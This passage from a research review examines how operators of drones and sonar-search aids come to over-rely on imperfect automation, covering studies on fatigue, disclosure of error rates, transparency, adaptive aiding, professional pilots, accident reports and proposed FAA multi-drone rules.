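The evidence is still limited because only ten people provided usable data. They gave about 200 ratings, five each at four reliability levels, and a second model had to estimate the trust values between ratings. Ratings are also hard to compare with an aid's reliability, because a trust score of 70 out of 100 is a different kind of quantity from being right in 70% of cases. Ratings often fail to predict behaviour, so a model that reproduced them perfectly might still not detect an operator about to accept a wrong alert.

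### Undersea search after a night without sleep

Fatigue can come from lost sleep as well as from time on task. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, studied military personnel who stayed awake for about 24 hours. The participants, all formally trained for the job, searched sonar images of the seabed for threatening objects. The analysis covers the 36 of 41 participants whom the researchers could confirm had stayed awake.

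Each person completed one session without an aid, at either 7 a.m. or 6 p.m. In the other three sessions, an aid circled suspected targets and the person accepted or rejected each circle. The aid missed targets and gave false alarms, but its error rates are secret.

| With the aid | Rested | 12:30 a.m. | 7 a.m. next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness (1–9) | about 4 | 6.4 | 8.1 |
| Main targets found | 79.4% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
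| Correct circles rejected | 21.7% | 17.4% | 19.4% |
| Wrong circles accepted | 26.8% | 21.2% | 23.1% |
| Trust in the aid (1–7) | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Time taken | 103 min | 84 min | 73 min |

The searchers became very sleepy and trusted the aid less, but they found about as many targets and used the aid in much the same way. This is the reverse of the ground robot experiment, where behaviour changed while trust stayed roughly constant. The evidence clearly favours no change in the share of targets found, but it is inconclusive on whether people accepted fewer wrong circles.

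By the last session, participants had become worse at judging their own work. They were more confident about their false alarms, and their confidence ratings differed less between correct and incorrect detections. This matters in real missions because commanders use such ratings to decide what to send to investigate or destroy an object.

The experiment does not show that the aid protected people from fatigue. Nobody worked without it while tired, and rested people found almost as many targets without it (78.7%). In an earlier experiment by the same group, people also maintained their performance overnight without an aid. It is also uncertain whether fatigue lowered trust, because people had the most experience of the aid's errors in the session when they were sleepiest. Smith and colleagues attribute the fall in trust to fatigue, partly because ratings of familiarity with the aid did not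 change, but people can learn about an aid's faults without feeling more familiar with it.

The study is a useful comparison for UAVs because its participants were trained and their task resembles aerial reconnaissance. They searched images from an unmanned vehicle for rare targets, with a location cue that could be wrong. But this was their only task, and they could take up to three hours over images that would not disappear. An operator with several UAVs may have 20 seconds to judge an image before the next task arrives, so a lapse of attention that only briefly delays a sonar analyst could make the UAV operator miss a target.

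## What helps operators depend on an aid appropriately

An operator who depends on an aid appropriately accepts its advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Researchers score these separately as *correct acceptance*, the share of right advice the operator follows, and *correct rejection*, the share of wrong advice the operator overrules. An operator who follows every recommendation scores 100% on correct acceptance and 0% on correct rejection, so a remedy for over-reliance has to raise correct rejection. Higher trust ratings don't show that the remedy works, because an operator who already trusts an aid too much would be worse off trusting it more.

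Researchers have tried telling operators what errors to expect, showing them how the aid reached its advice, and giving help only when they need it.

### Telling operators how the aid errs

Telling operators which errors to expect should mean they don't have to learn this slowly from experience. Consistent with this, participants in Bowden and colleagues' study caught a failure more often when they expected low reliability.

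Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tested disclosure with 70 people who searched sonar images of the seabed for mines. An aid drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. Each person searched 100 images with each of the aid's two settings, and half of the images contained a mine.

| | Fewer false alarms | More false alarms |
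|---|---|---|
| Mines marked, out of 50 | 39 | 45 |
| False alarms on 50 images without a mine | 6 | 12 |
| Images the aid got right | 83% | 83% |
| Alerts that were true | 87% | 79% |
| Silences that were correct | 80% | 88% |

(The last two rows follow from the counts above them.)

All participants knew that the aid was imperfect and that its false alarm rate could change, but only one group learned which setting was in use. The uninformed group reported mines more readily when the aid gave more false alarms, while the informed group hardly changed. Knocton and colleagues suggest that the uninformed group's shift may reflect automation bias, since mines were equally common at both settings.

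The informed group also trusted the aid more. Disclosure made people less likely to follow the aid's errors, but it did not help them tell mines from other objects more accurately. Across both groups, people were right on 81% of images with one setting of the aid and 82% with the other. They would have been right on 83% if they had copied the aid, and they were right on 84% without it after some practice.

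The instructions may be partly to blame. They gave the false alarm rate as 12% or 24% of "the trials", but these were percentages of the images without a mine. Someone who took the higher figure literally would expect 24 false alarms for every 45 true alerts, so they would think 65% of alerts were true when 79% were. Even when the false alarm rate is stated correctly, operators cannot judge from it alone how far to believe an alert. Knocton and colleagues recommend testing the positive predictive value instead, which is the share of alerts that are true. For the invented UAV aid that searched 1,000 images, "about one alert in seven is real" is easier to act on than "5% of empty images cause a false alarm".

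Telling operators an aid's error rate takes only a few words of instruction, if somebody knows the rate in the conditions of the mission. Knowing about the errors may not be enough for a busy operator. The pilots in Wickens and colleagues' eye-tracking study knew which kind of error to expect, yet false alarms still impaired their fault detection under high workload.

A more precise form of disclosure is to show the aid's confidence with each recommendation. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, had 131 students choose between two unmanned vehicles for each of 200 missions. A computer adviser recommended the right vehicle 75% of the time, and about half of the students also saw whether it was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When its confidence was lower, these students rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right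 advice, took longer and rated their workload higher. Overall, students who saw the confidence ratings did no better than those who didn't.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft also describe an experiment on pilots' decisions about in-flight icing. Pilots who saw the aid's current confidence were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. But many said they always disagreed with low-confidence advice. With two options, doing so improves accuracy only if such advice is wrong more than half the time.

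### Showing how the aid reached its advice

Researchers call an aid *transparent* if it shows the operator its goal, the reasons for its recommendation and the predicted outcome. The operator should then be able to find the faulty step behind a wrong recommendation.

Loft's group at the University of Western Australia has tested this repeatedly with the vehicle-choice task. Each vehicle has a travel time, a fuel consumption and a risk of discovery, and the importance of these three factors varies between missions. Conditions along the route, such as rain, can change a vehicle's figures. With low transparency, students see the recommendation and how the adviser weighed the factors. With high transparency, they also see a bar graph of its calculations.

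Suppose a vehicle needs 20 minutes to arrive and rain will add 5. If the adviser has overlooked the rain, the vehicle's bar on the graph shows 20 minutes with no rain symbol above it. A student can see the mistake by comparing the graph with the map, but if they read only the graph, the recommendation of the wrong vehicle looks well supported.

Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments on transparency, about half of them military. In six, people had to evaluate an aid's proposals, the situation where accepting and rejecting correctly matters most. Three of these found that transparency improved both, and another found no effect. None found a change in workload. Transparency made responses faster in two experiments, slower in one and no different in another.

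The review is encouraging, but van de Merwe and colleagues could not pool the results statistically because some papers reported too little detail. The experiments had 10 to 176 participants, and 12 of the 17 used people who were not experts in the task. In one of the six experiments on proposals, airline pilots checked the proposed plans less when the aid was more transparent. Less checking saves time if the plans are good, but it could also be a sign of over-reliance.

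Later results on wrong advice were less favourable. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two more experiments with the vehicle-choice task, with 73 and 88 students and an adviser that was right 80% of the time, and pools their results with those of four earlier experiments by the same group. High transparency led students to accept more of the right advice, decide faster, report less workload and trust the adviser more. It did not lead them to reject more of the wrong advice, and it made them more inclined to agree with the adviser in general.

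So in this task transparency mainly reduced the neglect of good advice. In the first of the two experiments, 80 of every 100 recommendations were right, and correct acceptance rose from 88% to 92%, or 3.2 more right choices per 100 missions. If both kinds of error did equal harm, correct rejection would have to fall by 16 percentage points to cancel that gain. But if following wrong advice did ten times as much harm as rejecting right advice, a fall of 1.6 points would cancel it. Each student saw only about ten wrong recommendations at each level of transparency, far too few for the experiment to detect such a small change.

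A meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, summarised in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, found that transparency greatly improved accuracy, moderately improved speed and also increased dependence on the automation. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft report that, in an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, people with a more transparent aid were less likely to reject its wrong advice and were worse at telling good advice from bad.

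People's expectations of the aid seem to matter. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft describe another experiment, in which participants learned how reliable the adviser was before each block of missions. Transparency helped them reject wrong advice when they knew that reliability was low, but not when they knew it was high, probably because they examined the reasoning only when they expected mistakes. If so, disclosing reliability and providing transparency may work better together than either does alone, but people would still have little reason to check the reasoning of an aid that seldom errs.

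#### Information without a recommendation

Some researchers argue that recommendations discourage checking, and that operators should get the analysis but make up their own minds. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tested this by varying the recommendations and the analysis separately. Their 142 students saw either no additional information, the results of the system's calculations, or both the results and the calculations. Everyone completed 60 missions with recommendations, which were right 82.5% of the time, and 60 without.

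Students chose the right vehicle on 89% of missions with recommendations and 85% without. The additional information improved accuracy only when it came with a recommendation, although the difference between the two situations was not significant. Removing the recommendation made students slightly better at judging whether the system's information was accurate (94% against 93%). They had to make this judgement after every mission, which may have encouraged them to check.

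The information also took time to read. Students who had it averaged 17.8 seconds per correct decision, compared with 14.2 seconds for those who did not. Those who saw the full calculations took less time (15.7 seconds) than those who saw only the results (19.9 seconds). This is compatible with the pooled analysis, which found faster decisions with more transparency than with less, because Gegoff and colleagues also had a group with no such information.

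#### Letting the operator choose

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues also let students choose whether to see the calculations for each mission. People might read an explanation more carefully when they have asked for it, just as people did better with a target-labelling aid they could switch on and off. Students asked for high transparency on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second. They chose it more often for missions they had rated difficult, but not for missions where a mistake would cost them more money.

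Letting the students choose whether to see the calculations did not make their decisions more accurate than either fixed level of transparency did. In the first experiment, having the choice raised their workload ratings. In the second, they trusted the adviser more when they had the choice than when transparency was fixed at low. About a fifth of the students never asked for the calculations, so a display that operators have to request may not reach those who check least.

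#### Explanations from several drones at once

The students in these experiments made one decision at a time, but a UAV supervisor may get explanations from several aircraft at once. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) showed 90-second videos of drone searches to 78 online workers and seven people with drone experience. The drones reported what they had detected and how they were responding, and some of the reports were wrong.

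When two drones reported events at about the same time, 64% of the workers understood both reports when the explanations were brief, compared with 48% when the explanations were detailed. The brief and detailed versions came from different videos, and each worker saw only one, so the difference is uncertain. In another video, a drone mistook an object for a person and began to follow it, and five of the seven experienced people believed that a person was there.

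Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse. But every video included an explanation, so the experiment cannot show how many people would have believed the drone without one. It does show that a wrong explanation can convince experienced people even when the drone's own video is on the screen.

### Giving help only when it is needed

*Adaptive automation* takes over part of the work only when the operator needs help. This could work better than an aid that is always on. Suppose, for example, that an operator identifies 90% of targets correctly when calm and 60% when busy, is busy half of the time, and follows the aid whenever it is on.

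| | Aid right 80% of the time | Perfect aid |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 75% | 75% |
| Aid always on | 80% | 100% |
| Aid on only when the operator is busy | 85% | 95% |

With the imperfect aid, adaptive help gives the best result because the aid performs better than a busy operator but worse than a calm one. A perfect aid is always better left on, at least for the task it covers, so an experiment with perfect automation cannot show this advantage.

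The benefit also depends on the system recognising when the operator needs help. If it misjudges this a third of the time, in both calm and busy periods, the 85% falls to 80%, and the adaptive aid is no better than one that is always on.

#### A trigger based on what the operator notices

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, tested adaptive help with 16 people who supervised one UAV and one ground vehicle. In each five-minute mission, participants had to identify 20 targets from the UAV, deal with stops by the ground vehicle, answer radio messages, and press a key each of the eight times an icon on the map moved.

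The aid identified the UAV's targets for participants. In the constant condition, it came on halfway through every mission. In the adaptive condition, it came on at the same point, but only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the first four map changes. Once on, it stayed on until the end. The table shows results for the second half of the mission, except for workload, which participants rated at the end.

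| | No aid | Constant aid | Adaptive aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Time to answer own call sign | 1.51 s | 1.48 s | 1.27 s |
| Workload rating (0–100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Both aids helped people keep track of the rest of the mission. People did significantly better with the adaptive aid than with the constant one on every measure in the table except the questions about the situation. Parasuraman and colleagues attribute this to the adaptive aid providing help when each person needed it.

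Better timing cannot account for the difference between 42.9% and 57.8%. The aid came on in 60 of the 64 missions in the adaptive condition, and it came on for everyone when the radio task was difficult. In those 60 missions, people got the same help at the same moment as in the constant condition. The results were also the same when Parasuraman and colleagues left out the people whose aid had not come on. The difference must therefore come from chance or from something else that differed between the conditions.

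Four map changes are also too few to measure how well someone is coping. If the chance of noticing each change is independent of the others, a person who normally notices 60% of them will fall below the threshold 18% of the time and get help they do not need. A person who normally notices only 30% will reach the threshold 35% of the time and get no help. A longer test would be more accurate but would delay the help.

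Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment shows that an aid that takes over one task can free people's attention for other tasks. It provides no evidence on whether people would have caught the aid's mistakes, because the researchers do not report any errors by the aid and did not analyse target identification after it took over.

#### Adaptive help from an imperfect aid

De Visser and Parasuraman (2011), in *Adaptive Aiding of Human-Robot Teaming*, then studied a target-recognition aid with low, medium and high reliability in a similar task with air and ground vehicles. People and the aid together did better than either did alone. A second experiment compared no aid, a constant aid and an adaptive aid that depended on how demanding the task was. With the adaptive aid, people reported less workload, more trust in it and more confidence in themselves.

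Lower workload is a real benefit, but neither it nor the additional trust shows that people rejected more of the aid's errors.

*What to Automate* (2013), which concerns operators of ground robots, warns that adaptive help can temporarily lower performance when it changes the level of automation. Measures other than performance can also trigger such help. In *Enhancing the effectiveness of human robot teaming with a closed loop system* (2017), a robot offered help based on several physiological measures of its human partner's workload. People's bodies respond very differently to the same workload, so such a system has to account for each person's pattern.

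An imperfect aid that comes on when operators are busiest also comes on when they have the least time to check it. Accepting its help unchecked may still be the right choice if the aid is more accurate than the overloaded operator, as in the invented example. To find out whether adaptive help reduces over-reliance, researchers would have to plant wrong identifications after the aid comes on and count how many of them operators catch. They would also need a comparison group whose aid came on equally often but at times unrelated to need, to isolate the effect of timing.

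## Whether the laboratory results hold for working operators

Most of the participants in these experiments were students or other volunteers. They had used their aid for an hour or two, usually saw it fail often, and lost at most a small prize for missing an error. The student pilots who were badly slowed by false alarms did not supervise UAVs for a living either.

Professional experience could change the results in either direction. It should help an operator see quickly whether an alert is true, and the fear of an accident is a good reason to check. But an operator whose aid rarely fails mostly sees it succeed. If an aid fails once in 100 hours, an operator with 900 hours has encountered only about nine failures, and may have noticed fewer.

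### Army operators with a target identification aid

Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested 22 qualified US Army operators in the Army's simulator for the Gray Eagle and Shadow aircraft. On average, the operators had about six years' experience and 878 flight hours. Each operator controlled the camera of a simulated Gray Eagle for an hour, searching a crowded civilian area for an important target. They also had to try out an aid, invented for the experiment, that announced enemy armoured personnel carriers and gave their map positions. Before each alert disappeared, the operator had to look for the vehicle and report whether it was there.

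The aid was 90% accurate for 11 operators and 70% accurate for the other 11. Wilson and colleagues describe its errors as false alarms, so these figures seem to be the share of alerts that were true. They wanted two groups with clearly different levels of trust for use in later research on fatigue, but the groups' scores on two standard trust questionnaires did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.77 and 0.82). Earlier research had led them to expect a difference of about one standard deviation, but they found a difference of less than 0.2.

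The small sample is part of the explanation. Wilson and colleagues had planned to test 34 people, but the pandemic limited them to 22. This reduced their chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation from about 80% to about 60%. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.8 to +1 standard deviations, so the expected effect is only just compatible with the result, but a moderate one is entirely possible.

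The two aids may also have been too similar. Earlier experiments that Wilson and colleagues used as models compared aids that were 87.5% and 56% reliable, or 100%, 80% and 60%. If the Army aid gave ten alerts in the hour, one group would have had one false alarm and the other three. Operators with the better aid did rate it as more consistent and were more willing to believe it over themselves when uncertain, but these were answers to single statements, which count for less than the full questionnaires. In the ground robot experiment, people's estimates also did not reliably distinguish a 55% aid from a 75% one, so a gap of 20 percentage points may be hard to perceive.

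The effect of expertise is harder to assess because the experiment had no inexperienced group. Experts might care less about an aid's accuracy because they can check its alerts easily. But Wilson and colleagues cite Madhavan and Wiegmann's suggestion that people lose trust when an aid fails on a target they find easy. Experts should find more targets easy, so they should lose trust in a poor aid faster. The small sample and the similar aids are enough to explain the result without any effect of expertise.

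Even a difference in trust would not have shown how the operators used the aid. Wilson and colleagues recorded the operators' actions on video, but their published results cover only the questionnaires. The operators also had orders to verify every alert, so trust could have had little effect on what they did.

The operators came to the laboratory in the evening, after duty days of more than 12 hours, and the difference in trust between the two aids was largest among the most tired. This fits the two-hour experiment in which students gradually depended less on a poor aid. But dividing 22 people by aid and by three levels of fatigue leaves fewer than four per group on average, so the pattern justifies little more than another experiment.

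### Delivery pilots with up to 96 drones

Operators in the experiments supervised two or four UAVs, but the drone delivery company Wing says its pilots can oversee many flights at once because its aircraft plan their own routes, check their own condition and need no human interaction on individual flights. Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) studied these pilots in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, a collaboration between Oregon State University and Wing.

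Seven Wing pilots took part, but the analysis covers six because the simulator had the wrong settings for one. They used Wing's own interface and a simulation of deliveries around Dallas and Fort Worth. Their main job was to watch for crewed aircraft and bad weather and pause deliveries if necessary. Each pilot completed two one-hour sessions. In the first, three pilots had drones from 10 bases and three had drones from 24, with about 30 in the air at a time. In the second, all six had many more.

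| | First session, 10 bases | First session, 24 bases | Second session, 24 bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Drones in the air, average | 27 | 31 | 76 |
| Drones in the air, maximum | 33 | 32 | 96 |
| Workload estimated from sensors (0–100) | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 92.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |

Adams and colleagues count a workload between 20 and 59 as normal. They also predicted workload from the average number of drones in the air during the sessions, using a model in which workload grows with the logarithm of that number. The model predicted average workloads of 78 for the smaller numbers of drones and 92 for the larger one, both well into overload. The pilots' actual workload was less than half the predicted level and hardly changed with the number of drones.

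This makes sense if the number of vehicles one person can supervise depends on how much manual work each one needs, because these drones needed almost none. Adams and colleagues go further and conclude that their results "debunk the traditional theory" that more aircraft mean worse performance. Six pilots are too few to support that conclusion, and all of them had the larger number of drones in the second session, so practice could have hidden some of the extra difficulty.

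The high scores on the questions about the situation are also less reassuring than they look. Of the 18 questions pilots answered in each session, 12 asked whether they expected to change the system's status or whether its operability would change soon. The right answer was no except in the last ten minutes, when the weather report changed to conditions in which the pilot should have paused deliveries. A pilot who missed this change but answered everything else correctly would still have scored 16 out of 18, or 89%.

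In the first session, four of the six pilots had not acted on the change in weather when the next question came, more than two minutes later. Three still had not acted more than five minutes after the change. Seven of the 12 answers that depended on noticing the weather were therefore wrong. The pilots did much better in the second session, which Adams and colleagues attribute to learning.

The weather display partly explains the slow responses. It was text on a slide that changed without an alert, not the tool the pilots used at work, and the first two pilots did not know when to expect an update. Still, the pilots were professionals with a normal workload, and most were slow to notice the one event that required them to step in. This is similar to the laboratory experiment in which most people overlooked a nearly perfect aid's single miss, although the tasks are too different to compare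 the rates.

The Wing study measures how people supervise highly automated aircraft. The drones' automation worked properly throughout, so the study does not show how people would respond to an aid that gave false alarms or missed a crewed aircraft.

Adams and colleagues planned a second phase that would vary other factors, such as the size of the area and the density of drones in it. No results from it appear to have been published. Adams's presentation at a NASA research centre in July 2025 covered the first phase, according to Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025). Adams argued there that the need to communicate affects performance and workload more than the number of aircraft does. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* describes separate research in which pilots successfully supervised four aircraft in complex situations. The difference between four aircraft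 and 76 suggests that any limit depends heavily on the work.

### Accidents in which the automation worked as designed

Accidents show what can happen when failures are rare and mistakes have serious consequences. In *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, a report for the FAA, Williams (2006) describes an accident involving a Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance aircraft that followed a prepared mission plan. After a temperature problem, the aircraft landed at an alternate airport, and the crew commanded it to taxi.

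The planning software set the speed to 155 knots between any two points on the route that differed enough in altitude. Its developers had intended this for descents, but two points on the ground also differed by that much. The aircraft accelerated, could not make a turn and ran off the runway, and its nose gear collapsed.

The crew did not know that the plan contained this speed. The Air Force scheduled ten days for validating each plan, so people could have found the error earlier. They may have trusted the software too much, or the check may not have been designed to find such an error. Once the aircraft was on the ground, more careful monitoring would have helped only if the crew could see the intended speed. An earlier report, *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004), argued that crews should have this information before an aircraft starts to taxi.

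An accident with the Army's Hunter looks more like complacency. A maintenance worker switched off the autopilot and forgot to switch it back on. One pilot took off by hand, then handed the aircraft to a pilot in the control station, who normally flew by setting the altitude, heading and speed for the autopilot to follow. The second pilot did not notice that the aircraft was descending until it was too late to save it. The control station did not show whether the autopilot was on. The pilot could have watched the altitude more closely, but had good reason to expect the autopilot to hold it.

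### Why accident reports give no rate of over-reliance

Accident reports record the errors that operators failed to catch in time, but not the ones they caught. Suppose the automation in one fleet makes 1,000 dangerous errors and the operators catch 990, while in another fleet it makes 20 and they catch 10. Each fleet has ten accidents, and the reports may look the same, but operators missed 1% of the errors in the first fleet and 50% in the second. Even these rates would not be enough to measure over-reliance, because a missed error is not necessarily a sign of it.

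The same problem affects judgements that operators use automation too little. Wilson and colleagues give the example of Army operators who land the Shadow by hand although its automatic landing system is highly reliable. Yet in Williams's data, which go up to April 2004, failures of that system contributed to 6 of 24 Shadow accidents. Pilots' errors in landing the Hunter by hand contributed to 7 of 32 Hunter accidents. Without the numbers of manual and automatic landings, these figures cannot show which method was safer, or whether the operators who avoided the automatic system were wrong to do so.

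The reports Williams used also lacked detail, and some described an accident in only one sentence. Many of the aircraft were cheap, so the armed forces investigated their accidents less thoroughly than those of crewed aircraft, and the Army had until recently classified the aircraft as ground vehicles. Williams sorted the accidents by the stated causes, the opinions of safety staff and personal judgement, using categories such as alarms, display design and procedural errors. There was no category for over-reliance, and Williams put the Hunter accident involving the autopilot under display design.

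Estimates of how often people contribute to UAV accidents vary widely. Aviation Today's *Learning from UAV Mishaps* (2005) cites studies of military accidents with estimates from 17% to about 60%. Williams found human factors in 21% of Shadow accidents and 67% of those involving the Predator, an Air Force aircraft with a very different control station.

### Rules on supervising several drones

ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements for Multi-UAS Components* explains that Part 107, the current US rule for small commercial drones, prohibits one person from operating several at once. Operators can apply to the FAA for a waiver. Companies have a financial reason to want broader permission, because they could then pay one operator to fly many aircraft.

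A proposed rule, Part 108, would allow routine flights beyond the operator's sight without case-by-case approval. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) says it would cover aircraft of up to 1,320 pounds that fly no higher than 400 feet, under an FAA permit or certificate. According to an industry interview in Robotics and Automation News (2025), the proposal would let one operator monitor several aircraft.

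The FAA's Part 108 rule is not yet final. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that the rule had been with the White House office that reviews regulations since 10 July. The legal deadline is 7 December.

The US Department of Transportation describes the proposal as performance-based, which generally means that a rule sets the result a company must achieve and leaves the method open. Such a rule could require companies to show that their supervisors notice failures in time. The department's official summary does not mention this requirement, so whether companies will have to show this will depend largely on the final text and on the evidence the FAA accepts under it.

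Researchers are still working out how to test the supervision of several aircraft. The working group that met at NASA in 2025 set up a subgroup on the question. According to Aptima's *NASA Ames March meeting continues progress to integrate unmanned aircraft systems*, the subgroup is developing measures of workload, system performance and safety. Workload alone would be a poor test, because Wing's pilots had a normal workload in the session where four of the six were slow to act on the weather.
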